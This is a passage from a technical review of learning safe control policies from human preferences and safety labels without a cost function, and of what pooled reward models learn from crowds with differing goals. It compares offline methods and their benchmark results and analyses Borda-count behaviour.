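In the two driving tasks, a blocked road and a lane change, the agent incurs a cost for leaving the road, speeding or getting too close to other cars. With a budget of 0.1, PbCRL had costs of 0.07 and 0.08 and returns of 36.4 and 51.4. The plain model exceeded the budget on both tasks, and RLSF stayed safe but had lower returns. On the blocked road, PbCRL's learned cost distribution was about as far from the true one as the plain model's (5.9 versus 6.0), so a better-shaped distribution, the main explanation for PbCRL's success on Goal, can hardly explain its success there.

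In all of these control experiments, a program computed the answers from the true cost, and PbCRL assumes that they contain no errors or inconsistencies. The offline trajectories came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, the same algorithm that serves as the oracle, so they may well include more behaviour near the true budget than an ordinary log would. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare a pair of very short clips. At that rate, people would need 17 to 28 hours to answer the 20,000 queries, and probably longer for navigation episodes, which last 1,000 steps each.

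## Can a safe policy be trained without a cost function?

A learned cost function is only a means of training a safe policy, and constrained training can exploit its mistakes, as it did with the plain Bradley-Terry model on the Goal task. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue that such errors accumulate over long control tasks and that skipping the cost function is better. Some offline methods train the policy directly on people's judgements, while others use the judgements to choose which logged behaviour the policy should imitate. Most of the experiments use DSRL, a public benchmark of logged trajectories with true rewards and costs, so a program can compute the judgements.

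### Using the policy to score behaviour

Gong and colleagues' method, PreSa (preference and safety alignment), learns from pairs of segments from a log. For each pair, someone says which segment does the task better, ignoring safety, and labels each segment safe or unsafe. PreSa receives neither a task reward nor a cost.

Training starts with *behaviour cloning*, which fits a policy to repeat the actions in the log. The result is a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. PreSa then scores any segment by how much more likely the new policy makes its actions than the reference policy did:

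$$\psi_\pi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Changing the policy changes the scores, so fitting the scores to people's judgements trains the policy directly.

The safety module compares each score with $z$, the average score over all segments. It gives the label "safe" a probability of $g(\psi_\pi(\sigma)-z)$ and "unsafe" a probability of $g(z-\psi_\pi(\sigma))$, where $g$ is again the logistic function. The preference module uses contrastive preference learning, which puts scores of a similar kind into the Bradley-Terry model. PreSa combines the two modules in one constrained problem:

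$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[-\log P_\pi(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\big[p_\pi(\text{correct safety label})\big]\ge\delta.$$

A Lagrange multiplier sets the balance during training, as in ordinary constrained training.

Suppose a log contains equal numbers of the delivery robot's two routes, and the reference policy picks each half the time. If a new policy takes the shortcut in 20% of runs, then with $\beta=1$ the shortcut scores $\log(0.2/0.5)=-0.92$ and the safe route scores $\log(0.8/0.5)=0.47$. The average is $-0.22$, so each route gets its correct label with probability $g(0.69)=0.67$. To raise that probability to $\delta=0.95$, the setting for one of the benchmark suites, the policy has to cut its use of the shortcut to about 0.3% of runs.

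Real segments have many steps, and an "unsafe" label lowers the probability of every action in the segment, including the harmless ones. PreSa relies on safe segments with similar steps to raise those probabilities again. The constraint also applies only to logged segments. Gong and colleagues prove that the average label probability on logged segments is close to its value on fresh segments, with a gap that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of segments. They present this as an assurance of safety in deployment, but the proof covers only fresh segments drawn from the same distribution as the log, and a deployed policy creates its own distribution.

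The main experiments covered 38 simulated tasks, with 10,000 pairs per task. A program labelled a segment unsafe if its cost exceeded a proportional share of the episode's budget. For example, a budget of 20 over 1,000 steps becomes 1.28 over 64 steps. Averaged over three budgets, PreSa stayed within budget on 31 of the 38 tasks, while Safe RLHF, adapted to these tasks with learned rewards and costs, did so on 11. But behaviour cloning on only the truly safe trajectories also stayed within budget on 31, and on the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks it had a higher average reward than PreSa (0.34 against 0.25 on a normalised scale). PreSa exceeded the budget on some of those 21 tasks by enough to bring its average cost to 1.23 times the budget. On Hopper, a one-legged runner with a speed limit, its cost was 5.9 times the budget.

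PreSa can work with much less data. On the eight tasks of BulletGym, a suite with shorter episodes, training on 2,000 pairs gave an average cost of 0.84 times the budget, about the same as training on 10,000. With 100 pairs, the cost was twice the budget. Wrong safety labels do more harm than wrong preferences. PreSa exceeded the budget on two of four tasks when Gong and colleagues flipped 30% of the safety labels, but on none when they flipped 30% of the preferences. Flipping the preferences did lower its reward on one task from 0.54 to 0.18.

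Gong and colleagues also collected real human judgements for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People compared segments on task completion, labelled them for safety, and gave overall (mixed) preferences that took both into account. They gave each type of answer in a separate run, with the segments reshuffled. People then judged trajectories from the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them.

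| Training method | Safe at the intersection | Safe at the U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa, with separate feedback | 87% | 83% |
| Contrastive preference learning, with mixed preferences | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF, adapted | 70% | 55% |

The raters also preferred PreSa's task completion to that of both other methods. This is useful evidence that asking about safety separately helps, but the test was small. With ten trajectories from each of three training runs, PreSa's lead over mixed preferences is about five trajectories in sixty.

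### Repairing a policy that already works

PreSa learns the task and the safety rules together. In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) instead start with a policy that already does the task well and try to make it safer. They adapt *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt by making the preferred response more likely, relative to a reference model.

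The difficulty is that trajectories rarely share a prompt. Two logged trips almost never pass through exactly the same state, so there are no ready-made pairs of actions to compare. PREFINE treats each logged state as the prompt and the logged action as one response, and samples the other response from the current policy. If the trajectory was safe, the logged action counts as the better one, $a^+$, and the sampled action as the worse one, $a^-$. If the trajectory was unsafe, the roles are reversed. With

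$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)},$$

the loss is $-\log g(\beta\Delta)$. For safe trajectories, PREFINE adds an imitation term, $-\lambda\log\pi(a^+\mid s)$, to keep the policy close to behaviour that earns a high reward.

Nobody has judged the sampled action, so its label is a guess. Even if a trip was dangerous, the action logged in the lobby was probably fine, and the alternative may be worse. Verma and colleagues measured how often the cost labels contradicted the comparisons. Over the first 200,000 training steps, the rate fell from about 70% to 62% on HalfCheetah and from 54% to 38% on Walker2d. The rates were even higher when the alternative was taken from the nearest logged state where possible. The imitation term keeps this noise from ruining the policy. Without that term, the return collapsed within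 10,000 steps.

PREFINE needs only 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories. It met the cost budget on 11 of 12 tasks and took about 1.5 hours to train, compared with more than 10 hours for two rival methods. Averaged over the tasks, the cost fell from 5.7 to 0.4 times the budget. The results only partly support Verma and colleagues' claim that the policies keep expert-level performance. The average normalised reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, and on BallRun, where a ball has to run fast without breaking a speed limit, it fell from 0.95 to 0.41. The researchers also used the true costs to sort trajectories into safe and unsafe. In practice, a person would have to find 100 trajectories that are both safe and successful.

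### Learning from bad examples

Clear failures may be easier to collect. A fleet operator might have recordings of drivers running red lights and a far larger set of unchecked trips. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) address this situation in *OSIL*. They assume that drivers do the task well on every trip, that the trips in the small "non-preferred" set are dangerous, and that the large set includes trips of every degree of safety.

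OSIL learns a cost model without being given any costs. The model assigns each state-action pair a value between 0 and 1. A Bradley-Terry loss trains it to give trajectories in the dangerous set a higher total than trajectories in the unchecked set, and another loss gives similar internal representations to actions from the same short stretch of a trajectory. The policy then imitates the unchecked trajectories, subject to a limit on its long-run cost under the learned model. In the previous section's terms, this is constrained training with imitation in place of the task reward. SafeMIL, another method that learns from non-preferred trajectories, also fits a cost model.

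Some of OSIL's comparisons are bound to be wrong. If 60% of the unchecked trips also take the delivery robot's shortcut, then 60% of the comparisons pair two dangerous trips and arbitrarily label the unchecked one safer. Burnwal and colleagues accept this because the unchecked trips are safer on average, and they report that the hard labels did not hurt performance. But the comparisons can't reveal a danger that is equally common in both sets of trips. If every driver in the fleet follows too closely, the model won't learn from the comparisons to penalize it.

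Burnwal and colleagues justify the imitation with a lower bound on return. The trained policy's return is at least that of the policy that produced the unchecked trips, minus a penalty that grows with the largest difference between the two policies in any state. Because the largest difference is impractical to control, the algorithm limits the average difference instead. The bound therefore motivates the method but does not strictly apply to it.

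### Filtering the log

The simplest way to avoid a cost function is to discard unsafe trajectories and imitate the rest. Someone still has to decide which to discard, and labelling every trajectory takes a lot of work. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, replace most of this labelling with comparisons of short clips and then use 200 labels to check the result.

Haroon and Fleming first train a network $V(s)$ that scores states for safety. The training data are pairs of clips, usually 30 steps long, with a label for which clip is safer. They fit $V$ with the Bradley-Terry model, using the sum of $V$ over each clip as the clip's score. $V$ is very close to a learned cost function with the sign reversed and the action left out. The important difference is that they use $V$ only to rank trajectories that already exist, whereas a constrained algorithm searches for new behaviour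 with low predicted cost and so tends to find behaviour whose cost the function underestimates.

A trajectory's score is the average of $V$ over its states. Individual values of $V$ are unreliable because the comparisons only determine sums, and about 97% of the states in the log appear in no comparison. Averaging over hundreds of states cancels much of this noise. Depending on the task, the network correctly ranked 80% to 100% of held-out pairs of clips with clearly different costs.

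The remaining choice is how many trajectories to keep. Haroon and Fleming draw 200 trajectories at random from the log and ask whether each one exceeded the budget. They then test the highest-scoring 15% of the log, aiming to show that at most 25% of this selection is unsafe, with at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that breaks this limit.

About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories will fall in the top 15%. Suppose exactly a quarter of the selection is unsafe. The number of unsafe trajectories among the 30 then follows, to a good approximation, a binomial distribution with a mean of 7.5. (The exact test uses the hypergeometric distribution, because the sample comes from a finite log without replacement.) The chance of seeing only a few is:

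| Unsafe trajectories among the 30 | Chance of seeing that many or fewer |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 20.3% |

Certification therefore allows at most four out of 30. With five, the data are too likely to have come from a selection at the limit. Four out of 30 is only 13%, so the sample has to be much cleaner than the limit requires.

If the top 15% passes, the procedure tests the top 20%, which contains about 40 labelled trajectories and passes if at most six of them are unsafe. It continues until a test fails, then returns the last selection that passed. Because the order is fixed, repeated testing does not raise the risk of a false positive. The procedure can certify an unacceptable selection only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

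If even the top 15% fails, the procedure uses the labels to estimate a cautious lower bound on the share of safe trajectories in the log. It then keeps that share of the log, choosing the highest-scoring trajectories, and reports the selection as uncertified. Whether or not the selection is certified, behaviour cloning then trains the policy on the selected trajectories.

The test often rejects acceptable data. With 30 labelled trajectories, a selection that is 20% unsafe passes about 26% of the time, and one that is 15% unsafe passes about 52%. More labels help if the unsafe share is low enough. On PointGoal1, the easier Goal task with the point robot, the test grants a certificate about two-thirds of the time with 200 labels, and Haroon and Fleming calculate that 360 would raise this to 90%.

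The 10% error level limits the chance that the procedure issues a wrong certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw of 200 labels thousands of times, and no more than 7.8% of draws on any task produced a wrong certificate. But a certificate deserves much less trust on a task that rarely gets one. On Ant, where the best-scoring trajectories were in fact too unsafe, the procedure certified 25 of 6,000 draws, and all 25 certificates were wrong, compared with about 7% of certificates on PointGoal1, where they are common.

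Errors in the comparisons do not threaten the guarantee. When Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30% of them, the ranking got worse, but false certificates stayed within the 10% level. Errors in the 200 labels matter far more. If a labeller misses one unsafe trajectory in three, a selection that is 25% unsafe looks about 17% unsafe, and its chance of passing with 30 labelled trajectories rises from 10% to about 42%. In the experiments, the true cost function supplied these labels without error, but a person would have to distinguish an episode with a cost of 25 from one with a cost of 26.

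### Twelve tasks within budget, four certificates

Haroon and Fleming tested the procedure on five running or swimming tasks with speed limits and ten navigation tasks. The policies met the budget on 12 of the 15. Three of the comparison methods had access to the true reward and cost at every step. CDT, the constrained decision transformer, predicts actions from a target return and a target cost. CPQ penalises unsafe actions as if they fell outside the data. COptiDICE looks for a reweighting of the logged data that satisfies the constraint.

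| Method | Safety information used | Tasks within budget, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safety curation | Clip comparisons and 200 trajectory labels | 12 |
| Imitation of the truly safe trajectories | A label on every trajectory | 12 |
| Imitation of trajectories chosen by a classifier | 200 trajectory labels | 11 |
| CDT | The cost of every step | 5 |
| CPQ | The cost of every step | 4 |
| Contrastive preference learning | The same clip comparisons | 4 |
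| COptiDICE | The cost of every step | 2 |
| Imitation of the truly safe clips | A label on every clip | 2 |
| Imitation of randomly chosen trajectories | None | 1 |

The certificate can't explain the gap between 12 and five. Only four tasks received a certificate (HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1). On the other eight successful tasks, the policy came from the uncertified fallback. Another version of the filter, which kept the estimated share of safe trajectories without a certificate, also met the budget on 12 tasks.

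The clip comparisons also contribute less than one might expect. A classifier trained only on the 200 labels was one task behind the full method, and with 400 labels it reached 13 tasks. The comparisons' main benefit is to leave all 200 labels free for the test, but even this advantage is small. When Haroon and Fleming trained the classifier on 100 labels and tested its selection on the other 100, it earned certificates about as often as the full method. Most of the safety seems to come from choosing whole trajectories and imitating them.

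The certified selection lowers reward as well as cost. On PointGoal1, imitating the entire log gave a return of 17.5 at a cost of 36.9, while the certified selection gave 7.2 at a cost of 8.7. The policy left about two-thirds of the cost budget of 25 unused, much like an agent trained with too high a fixed penalty. On PointButton1, the policy stayed within budget, but its return was −0.1. Wherever CDT was safe, including on four of the five speed-limit tasks, it had a higher return than the filter.

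Stricter cost targets brought CDT within budget on two more tasks, Swimmer and PointCircle2, but none worked on the eight Goal and Button tasks. On CarGoal1, CDT's cost was 37.8 with a target of 25 and 40.9 with a target of 5. Training it only on the certified selection lowered the cost to 6.8, but its return fell from about 26 to 7.5. All 36 CDT runs met the budget across the four certified tasks, with three different selections for each task. Filtering can therefore help even when someone has written the cost function. In a further experiment on five BulletGym tasks, the filter met the budget on all five, but the return on DroneRun fell from 383 to 42. The certification test cannot detect when a safe selection no longer teaches the task.

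PreSa was within budget on ten of the same 15 tasks in Gong and colleagues' study. The counts are not strictly comparable because PreSa's results are averages over three budgets and its training used 20,000 segment labels per task.

### Why weighting single steps fails

The usual alternative to discarding whole trajectories is to keep all the data and weight each logged action by how safe it is. This retains the harmless steps in a dangerous trajectory, of which there may be hundreds. Haroon and Fleming tried this on nine of the tasks, using the exact cost of each step to set the weights. The resulting cost was 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, against a budget of 20. With weights based on exact *future* costs, the results were higher still, at 297 and 251.

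A small example from their proofs shows how this can happen. A robot moving along a corridor must choose a safe or a risky action at every step, and a single risky action exceeds the budget. In the log, 20% of trips come from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest come from a driver who acts safely 70% of the time, independently at each step. The state records only the robot's position, so a policy has no information about which driver it is supposed to follow. At each position, $0.2+0.8\times0.7=76\%$ of the logged actions are safe.

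Now suppose the weights are correct at every step and count each safe action 20 times as much as a risky one. The cloned policy acts safely with probability

$$\frac{0.76\times20}{0.76\times20+0.24}\approx0.984.$$

Even if the policy is very likely to act safely on any one step, its chance of a completely safe trip is 86% over ten steps, 21% over 100 and less than one in a million over 1,000. The expert's trips were safe because every action in them was safe, and weighting each step separately loses this pattern. If we keep only the trips with zero cost, the data contains no risky actions, and the cloned policy is safe on trips of any length.

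The failure isn't inevitable, because real states carry more information than a position in a corridor. On PointGoal1, very sharp weights based on the learned score brought the cost down to 16.4, which is within budget, and gave a higher return than imitating the selected trajectories. No setting worked on CarGoal2 or PointGoal2. Haroon and Fleming generally got better results when they weighted by the learned score than by the exact costs. They attribute this to the learned score flagging the states that lead up to a violation, whereas the exact cost is zero until the violation happens.

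Cutting trajectories into clips causes a similar problem. Policies trained to imitate only the safe clips met the budget on two of 15 tasks, even though every clip was labeled correctly. A clip can count as safe because it ends just before a collision, and a policy that imitates it learns to approach the obstacle but not to turn away.

### When clean data still give an unsafe policy

A certificate describes the training data, and a policy trained on those data can still be unsafe. The clearest case is Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot with a speed limit. The data selected for it were 14.5% unsafe, well below the limit of 25%, though they came from the fallback and had no certificate. The policy cloned from them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20, and results varied widely between training runs. A policy that imitated only the truly safe trajectories also exceeded the budget,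 at 36.8.

A cloned policy makes small errors, which lead to states that the log covers poorly, where it makes larger ones. The standard bound on the resulting extra cost grows with the square of the episode's length, so it is far too loose to give a useful guarantee over 1,000 steps. Having too few examples makes the errors worse. On Swimmer, selecting more data with the same scores reduced the cost to 14.6, because the fallback had discarded data that the policy needed. On Hopper, discarding that much data made the policy safe, reducing the cost from 33 to 3, so a user can't simply keep more data in every case.

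HalfCheetah is a more extreme example. The lowest-return trajectories that Haroon and Fleming selected had an average cost of 39.9, compared with 115 for the whole log, but the policy trained on them had a cost of 109. Many low-return trajectories are incoherent, and imitating them does not reproduce their returns or costs.

The other two failures, PointButton2 and PointCircle2, have a different cause. Even a policy trained to imitate every truly safe trajectory exceeded the budget on both tasks, so a better filter would probably not have helped. The procedure correctly did not certify either one.

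Finding out whether a policy is safe requires running it. Haroon and Fleming ran each trained policy for 2,000 new episodes and recorded the numerical costs. They could certify an average cost within budget on ten of the 15 tasks, but individual episodes could still exceed it. Pooled over all the tasks, the upper limit on the chance of an episode exceeding its budget was 22%, compared with 63% for imitation of the whole log and 24% for imitation of the truly safe trajectories. Such trials are easy to run in a simulator, but outside one they carry the risk that offline training was meant to avoid.

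## What does one reward model learn from a crowd with different goals?

The methods described so far mostly rely on someone separating safety from the task in advance. Lin and Brown instead start with comparisons from many people with different goals, and aim to apply what those people agree on about safety to a new task.

### A personal part and a shared penalty

In their model, a hidden variable $z$ stands for what a particular person wants, and that person's reward is

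$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a),\qquad r_{\text{share}}(s,a)=\begin{cases}-K & \text{if }(s,a)\text{ is unsafe,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first part covers personal matters such as a destination or a preferred speed, while the second is the same for everyone. People choose between segments by the sum of the two parts, so their answers are mixed preferences, and the log does not record $z$. The new task comes with a reward $r_{\text{new}}$ that does not account for safety. The ideal policy would maximise $r_{\text{new}}+r_{\text{share}}$, but nobody observes $r_{\text{share}}$.

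The split between the two parts is not unique. If everyone who uses the delivery robot dislikes the muddy yard behind the building, we can't tell from their comparisons whether the yard is dangerous or merely unpopular. Any method that looks for what users' preferences have in common will find shared tastes along with shared safety concerns.

The obvious approach is to pool all the answers, fit one reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry loss, and add its output to the new task's reward. Whether this can work depends on what a single model learns from people who disagree.

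### Counting wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, answer that question for any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the model doesn't receive as input. They prove that the model ranks alternatives by their *Borda count*, the basis of a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman, Jean-Charles de Borda. For a finite set $\mathcal T$ of trajectories, the Borda count of $\tau$ is its average chance of winning a comparison:

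$$BC(\tau)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{\tau'\in\mathcal T}p(\tau\succ\tau'),$$

where $p(\tau\succ\tau')$ is the share of answers, across the whole crowd, that favour $\tau$. A tie counts as half a win, and so does the comparison of a trajectory with itself.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let $\hat u(\tau)$ be the learned score of a trajectory and $g$ the logistic function. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

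$$\sum_{\tau'}g\big(\hat u(\tau)-\hat u(\tau')\big)=\sum_{\tau'}p(\tau\succ\tau').$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $\tau$, and the right side is the number $\tau$ actually gets. The predicted number is the same increasing function of the score for every trajectory, so one trajectory has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. This result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give every trajectory any score.

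Suppose the log holds four kinds of trajectory: fast and safe, slow and safe, fast and unsafe, and slow and unsafe. One person supplies 80% of the data and prefers fast trajectories, while another supplies 20% and prefers slow ones. Both care more about safety than speed. Each row below shows how often one kind of trajectory is preferred to each of the others.

| | Fast-safe | Slow-safe | Fast-unsafe | Slow-unsafe | Total |
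|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-safe | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Slow-safe | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Fast-unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Slow-unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Dividing the totals by four gives the Borda counts and leaves the order unchanged. Both safe trajectories rank above both unsafe ones, so the pooled ranking preserves the preference for safety. It also preserves the majority's preference for speed, since fast ranks above slow among both the safe and the unsafe trajectories.

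The order gives little information about the size of the gaps. To predict that fast-safe beats slow-safe 80% of the time, the model needs a gap of about $\log 4\approx1.4$ between their scores. Nobody picks an unsafe trajectory over a safe one, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between safe and unsafe scores grows, and only regularisation (a term that discourages large scores) limits that gap. The penalty the model learns therefore need not resemble $K$.

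### When safe ranks above unsafe

Lin and Brown turn the example into a theorem. If trajectories have $L$ steps and

$$K>2L\max_{s,a,z}|r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)|,$$

then the learned model scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. Suppose personal rewards lie between −1 and 1 and trajectories have 16 steps. In the worst case, the safe trajectory earns −16 from the personal part and the unsafe one earns +16, a difference of 32. If $K$ is above 32, a single violation outweighs even that, so everyone prefers the safe trajectory. It then wins at least as often as the unsafe one against every opponent, and more often when the two meet, so its Borda count is higher.

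The argument holds only if everyone penalizes the hazard. Suppose those who prefer fast trajectories don't notice it and are indifferent between the safe and unsafe versions of each speed. The totals become 2.9 for fast-safe, 2.5 for fast-unsafe, 1.5 for slow-safe and 1.1 for slow-unsafe. A fast trajectory through the hazard now ranks above a slow one that avoids it, because the 20% who see the danger can change the ranking only where the others are indifferent.

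Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case with a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant need it badly, but the Borda count reflects only which answer they preferred, not how much it mattered to them, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. A rare but severe danger that few people recognise would be given too little weight for the same reason.

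The experiments don't meet the theorem's condition. Lin and Brown set $K$ to 10, because larger penalties made it much harder to train the agents that produced the log. In Reach, where a ball has to get to a target without entering hazardous regions, they compare segments of 16 steps. The personal reward there is at most 1 per step, so the theorem requires a $K$ above 32. Segments in the other five environments have 64 steps. In one of these, Run, a ball should move at a chosen speed between two walls that it can pass through, and the theorem requires a $K$ above 128.

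The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, falling short of it can change which segment a person prefers. In Run, the personal reward is $e^{-0.5|v-v^*|}$ per step, where $v$ is the speed and $v^*$ is the person's preferred speed. For someone who prefers a speed of 5, a segment at exactly that speed with five steps outside the walls scores $64-50=14$. A safe segment in which the ball stands still scores $64\times e^{-2.5}\approx5.3$, so this person prefers the unsafe one. Someone who wants the ball to stand still has the opposite preference, so the theorem's premise that everybody agrees on every such pair is false here.

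Even so, the learned models in Run and HalfCheetah gave higher rewards to safe samples than to unsafe ones. A good speed can usually make up for violations only when a segment contains very few of them.

### Models that cannot score freely

The Borda result also assumes that each trajectory can have its own score, whereas a real reward model adds up per-step scores from one network. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that a model whose score is linear in fixed features can violate unanimity by scoring B above A even when everyone prefers A. Halpern and colleagues explain that the loss has to fit all the comparisons with one set of parameters, so comparisons that are very common, or that involve large differences in the features, can dominate the fit at the expense of a pair on which everyone agrees.

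More flexible models do not remove the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that unanimity can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks that have one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Their proofs rely on constructed cases, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, tested a real dataset that records each annotator's answers. Their alternative method for fitting a linear reward produced 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than the Bradley-Terry fit, so such violations occur in practice.

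A shared safety penalty is less vulnerable to this failure than an arbitrary unanimous preference. Suppose $K$ is large enough for the theorem and the model can recognise unsafe steps. Lowering the score of every unsafe step by the same amount then improves the fit on every pair with different numbers of violations and changes nothing on the other pairs. People disagree about taste only on those other pairs, so their disagreements don't counteract the penalty. Without regularisation, training widens the gap until every safe trajectory scores higher than every unsafe one.

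The protection disappears if the model's inputs don't reveal the hazard. It also weakens if something limits the size of the scores, because safety and taste must then share a limited range. Hollender and Kraiczy show that such a limit can make a linear model reverse a preference even with only one voter. Lin and Brown lightly penalise large scores when they train their pooled model.

### When the majority's taste takes over

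The second theorem concerns pairs on which people disagree. Let $N(\tau,\tau',z)$ be the number of trajectories that person $z$ ranks strictly between $\tau$ and $\tau'$. The model's order matches that of person $z_k$ on every pair if that person's share of the data satisfies

$$p(z_k)>\frac{|\mathcal T|-1}{\min N(\tau,\tau',z_k)+|\mathcal T|},$$

where the minimum runs over the disputed pairs.

In the example with four trajectories, the two safe trajectories form one disputed pair and the two unsafe ones form the other. Nobody ranks anything between the two members of either pair, so the minimum is 0 and the threshold is $3/4$, which the fast person's 80% share exceeds. However, the learned preference between fast and slow flips at 50%, since fast-safe leads slow-safe by $p-(1-p)$ when the fast person's share is $p$. The theorem's threshold is higher because it allows for everyone else opposing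 the fast person by the largest margin possible in a ranking of four trajectories, which is three wins per disputed pair. Here the slow person's margin is only one. A tighter bound in the paper's appendix uses the actual rankings, assumes there are no ties, and gives 50%.

The main bound is nearly useless for large sets of trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories and one disputed pair, adjacent in the majority's ranking, it requires the majority's share to exceed 99.9%. In the experiments' ten-to-one data, the majority's share is only 91% when the crowd has two goals and 77% when it has four, so the theorem as stated could hardly have predicted the bias that appeared.

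However, the majority doesn't always win. Suppose the log holds three safe trajectories: fast, slow and very slow. Sixty per cent of the data comes from someone who ranks them in that order, and 40% from someone who ranks them slow, very slow, fast. The totals are 1.7 for fast, 1.9 for slow and 0.9 for very slow. Slow comes first, even though 60% of the answers comparing it with fast favour fast, because the minority ranks fast two places below slow. Fast wins only if more than two-thirds of the data comes from the first person.

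Adding a near-copy of the very slow trajectory raises that threshold to three-quarters, and adding ten raises it to 92%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues report this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a general weakness of Bradley-Terry training. It seems especially relevant for logs of robot behaviour, which can contain thousands of nearly identical runs. Whose preferences the model learns then depends partly on which runs are in the log. Safe trajectories still rank above unsafe ones, as long as everyone agrees on those pairs.

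Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule. Suppose 45% of the data on the four trajectories comes from people who prefer fast and 55% from people who prefer slow. With honest answers, slow-safe wins by 3.05 to 2.95. If the fast group pretends to find slow-safe worse than both unsafe trajectories, its total drops to 2.15 and fast-safe wins. The lie also raises the totals of the unsafe trajectories from about 1 each to 1.4 and 1.5. They remain below both safe ones here, but a larger group telling the same lie could push them above slow-safe.

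### Adding the learned reward to a new task

*Reward combination* trains the new policy on

$$r'(s,a)=(1-\omega)\,r_{\text{new}}(s,a)+\omega\,\hat r(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the pooled reward model and $\omega$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the new task favours slow trajectories and pays extra for cutting through the hazard, while the model comes from the crowd that mostly likes speed:

| Trajectory | New task reward | Learned score |
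|---|---|---|
| Slow-unsafe | 10 | −4 |
| Slow-safe | 6 | 2.6 |
| Fast-unsafe | 4 | −2.6 |
| Fast-safe | 0 | 4 |

The slow, safe trajectory is the right one, but the robot chooses it only if $\omega$ is between 0.38 and 0.81. Below that range, the robot takes the slow, unsafe trajectory. Above it, the robot is safe but goes fast, because the old crowd's preference for speed outweighs the new task. If the designer multiplies every task reward by ten, the task stays the same but the range moves to between 0.86 and 0.98, so a weight of 0.5, which worked before, is now unsafe. The designer has the same difficulty as when choosing a fixed penalty, but the weight also has an upper limit.

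The upper limit on the weight depends on how lopsided the crowd is. With an even split, the learned preference for speed is zero, and any weight from 0.38 up to, but not including, 1 works. With a ten-to-one split, the gap in preference grows to $\log 10\approx2.3$, and the upper limit falls to 0.72 if the safety gap stays the same. If the task rewards speed less or the hazard more, there may be no weight that works.

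Lin and Brown tested ten weights, from 0.1 to 1, in six simulated environments. The simulated people differed in their preferred target, speed or direction of travel, and the new tasks included goals that nobody in the crowd had. The balanced data had the same number of answers for every goal, while the imbalanced data had ten times as many for one goal as for each of the others. Lin and Brown standardised the learned reward because its scale was often much larger than the task reward's.

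The next table gives the results for offline training, averaged over all ten weights. A reward of 1 matches the oracle and 0 matches random actions. A cost of 1 matches an agent trained only on the task reward.

| Environment | Balanced: reward; cost | Ten to one: reward; cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.88; 0.30 | 1.04; 0.43 |
| Run | 0.99; 0.03 | 0.91; 0.47 |
| Circle | 0.96; 0.13 | 0.82; 0.14 |
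| Ant | 0.90; 0.37 | 0.85; 0.34 |
| Swimmer | 1.29; 0.12 | 0.61; 0.14 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.41; 1.17 | 1.35; 1.19 |
| Average | 1.07; 0.35 | 0.93; 0.45 |

Imbalance lowers the average reward and raises the average cost, but two environments are responsible for most of the change. Swimmer accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in reward; without it, the average would have dropped only from 1.03 to 0.99. In Reach, the reward went up. Run accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in cost, and its results varied so much between training runs that the standard deviation was as large as the mean.

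Averaging over weights also mixes very different policies. Rewards above 1 usually mean that the agent gets more reward by breaking the safety rule, which the oracle follows. On HalfCheetah, the average cost was higher than even that of the agent with no safety signal, though the cost at equal weights was far lower. Nobody would deploy an average of ten policies, so these figures mostly measure how much harm a careless choice of weight can do.

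On the imbalanced data, a weight of 0.1 gave high rewards but high costs on many tasks. A weight of 0.9 kept every task safe but gave high rewards only on tasks close to the majority's goal. The two theorems suggest this would happen, because the reward model learns the majority's goal along with the danger.

The online results fit this account better than the offline results. When the agent could collect new experience, imbalance reduced the average reward from 1.15 to 0.83 but barely changed the cost (from 0.34 to 0.32). The theorems predict a distorted taste but give no reason to expect worse safety, so the higher offline cost, most of it from Run, probably has another cause.

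### When the goals are known

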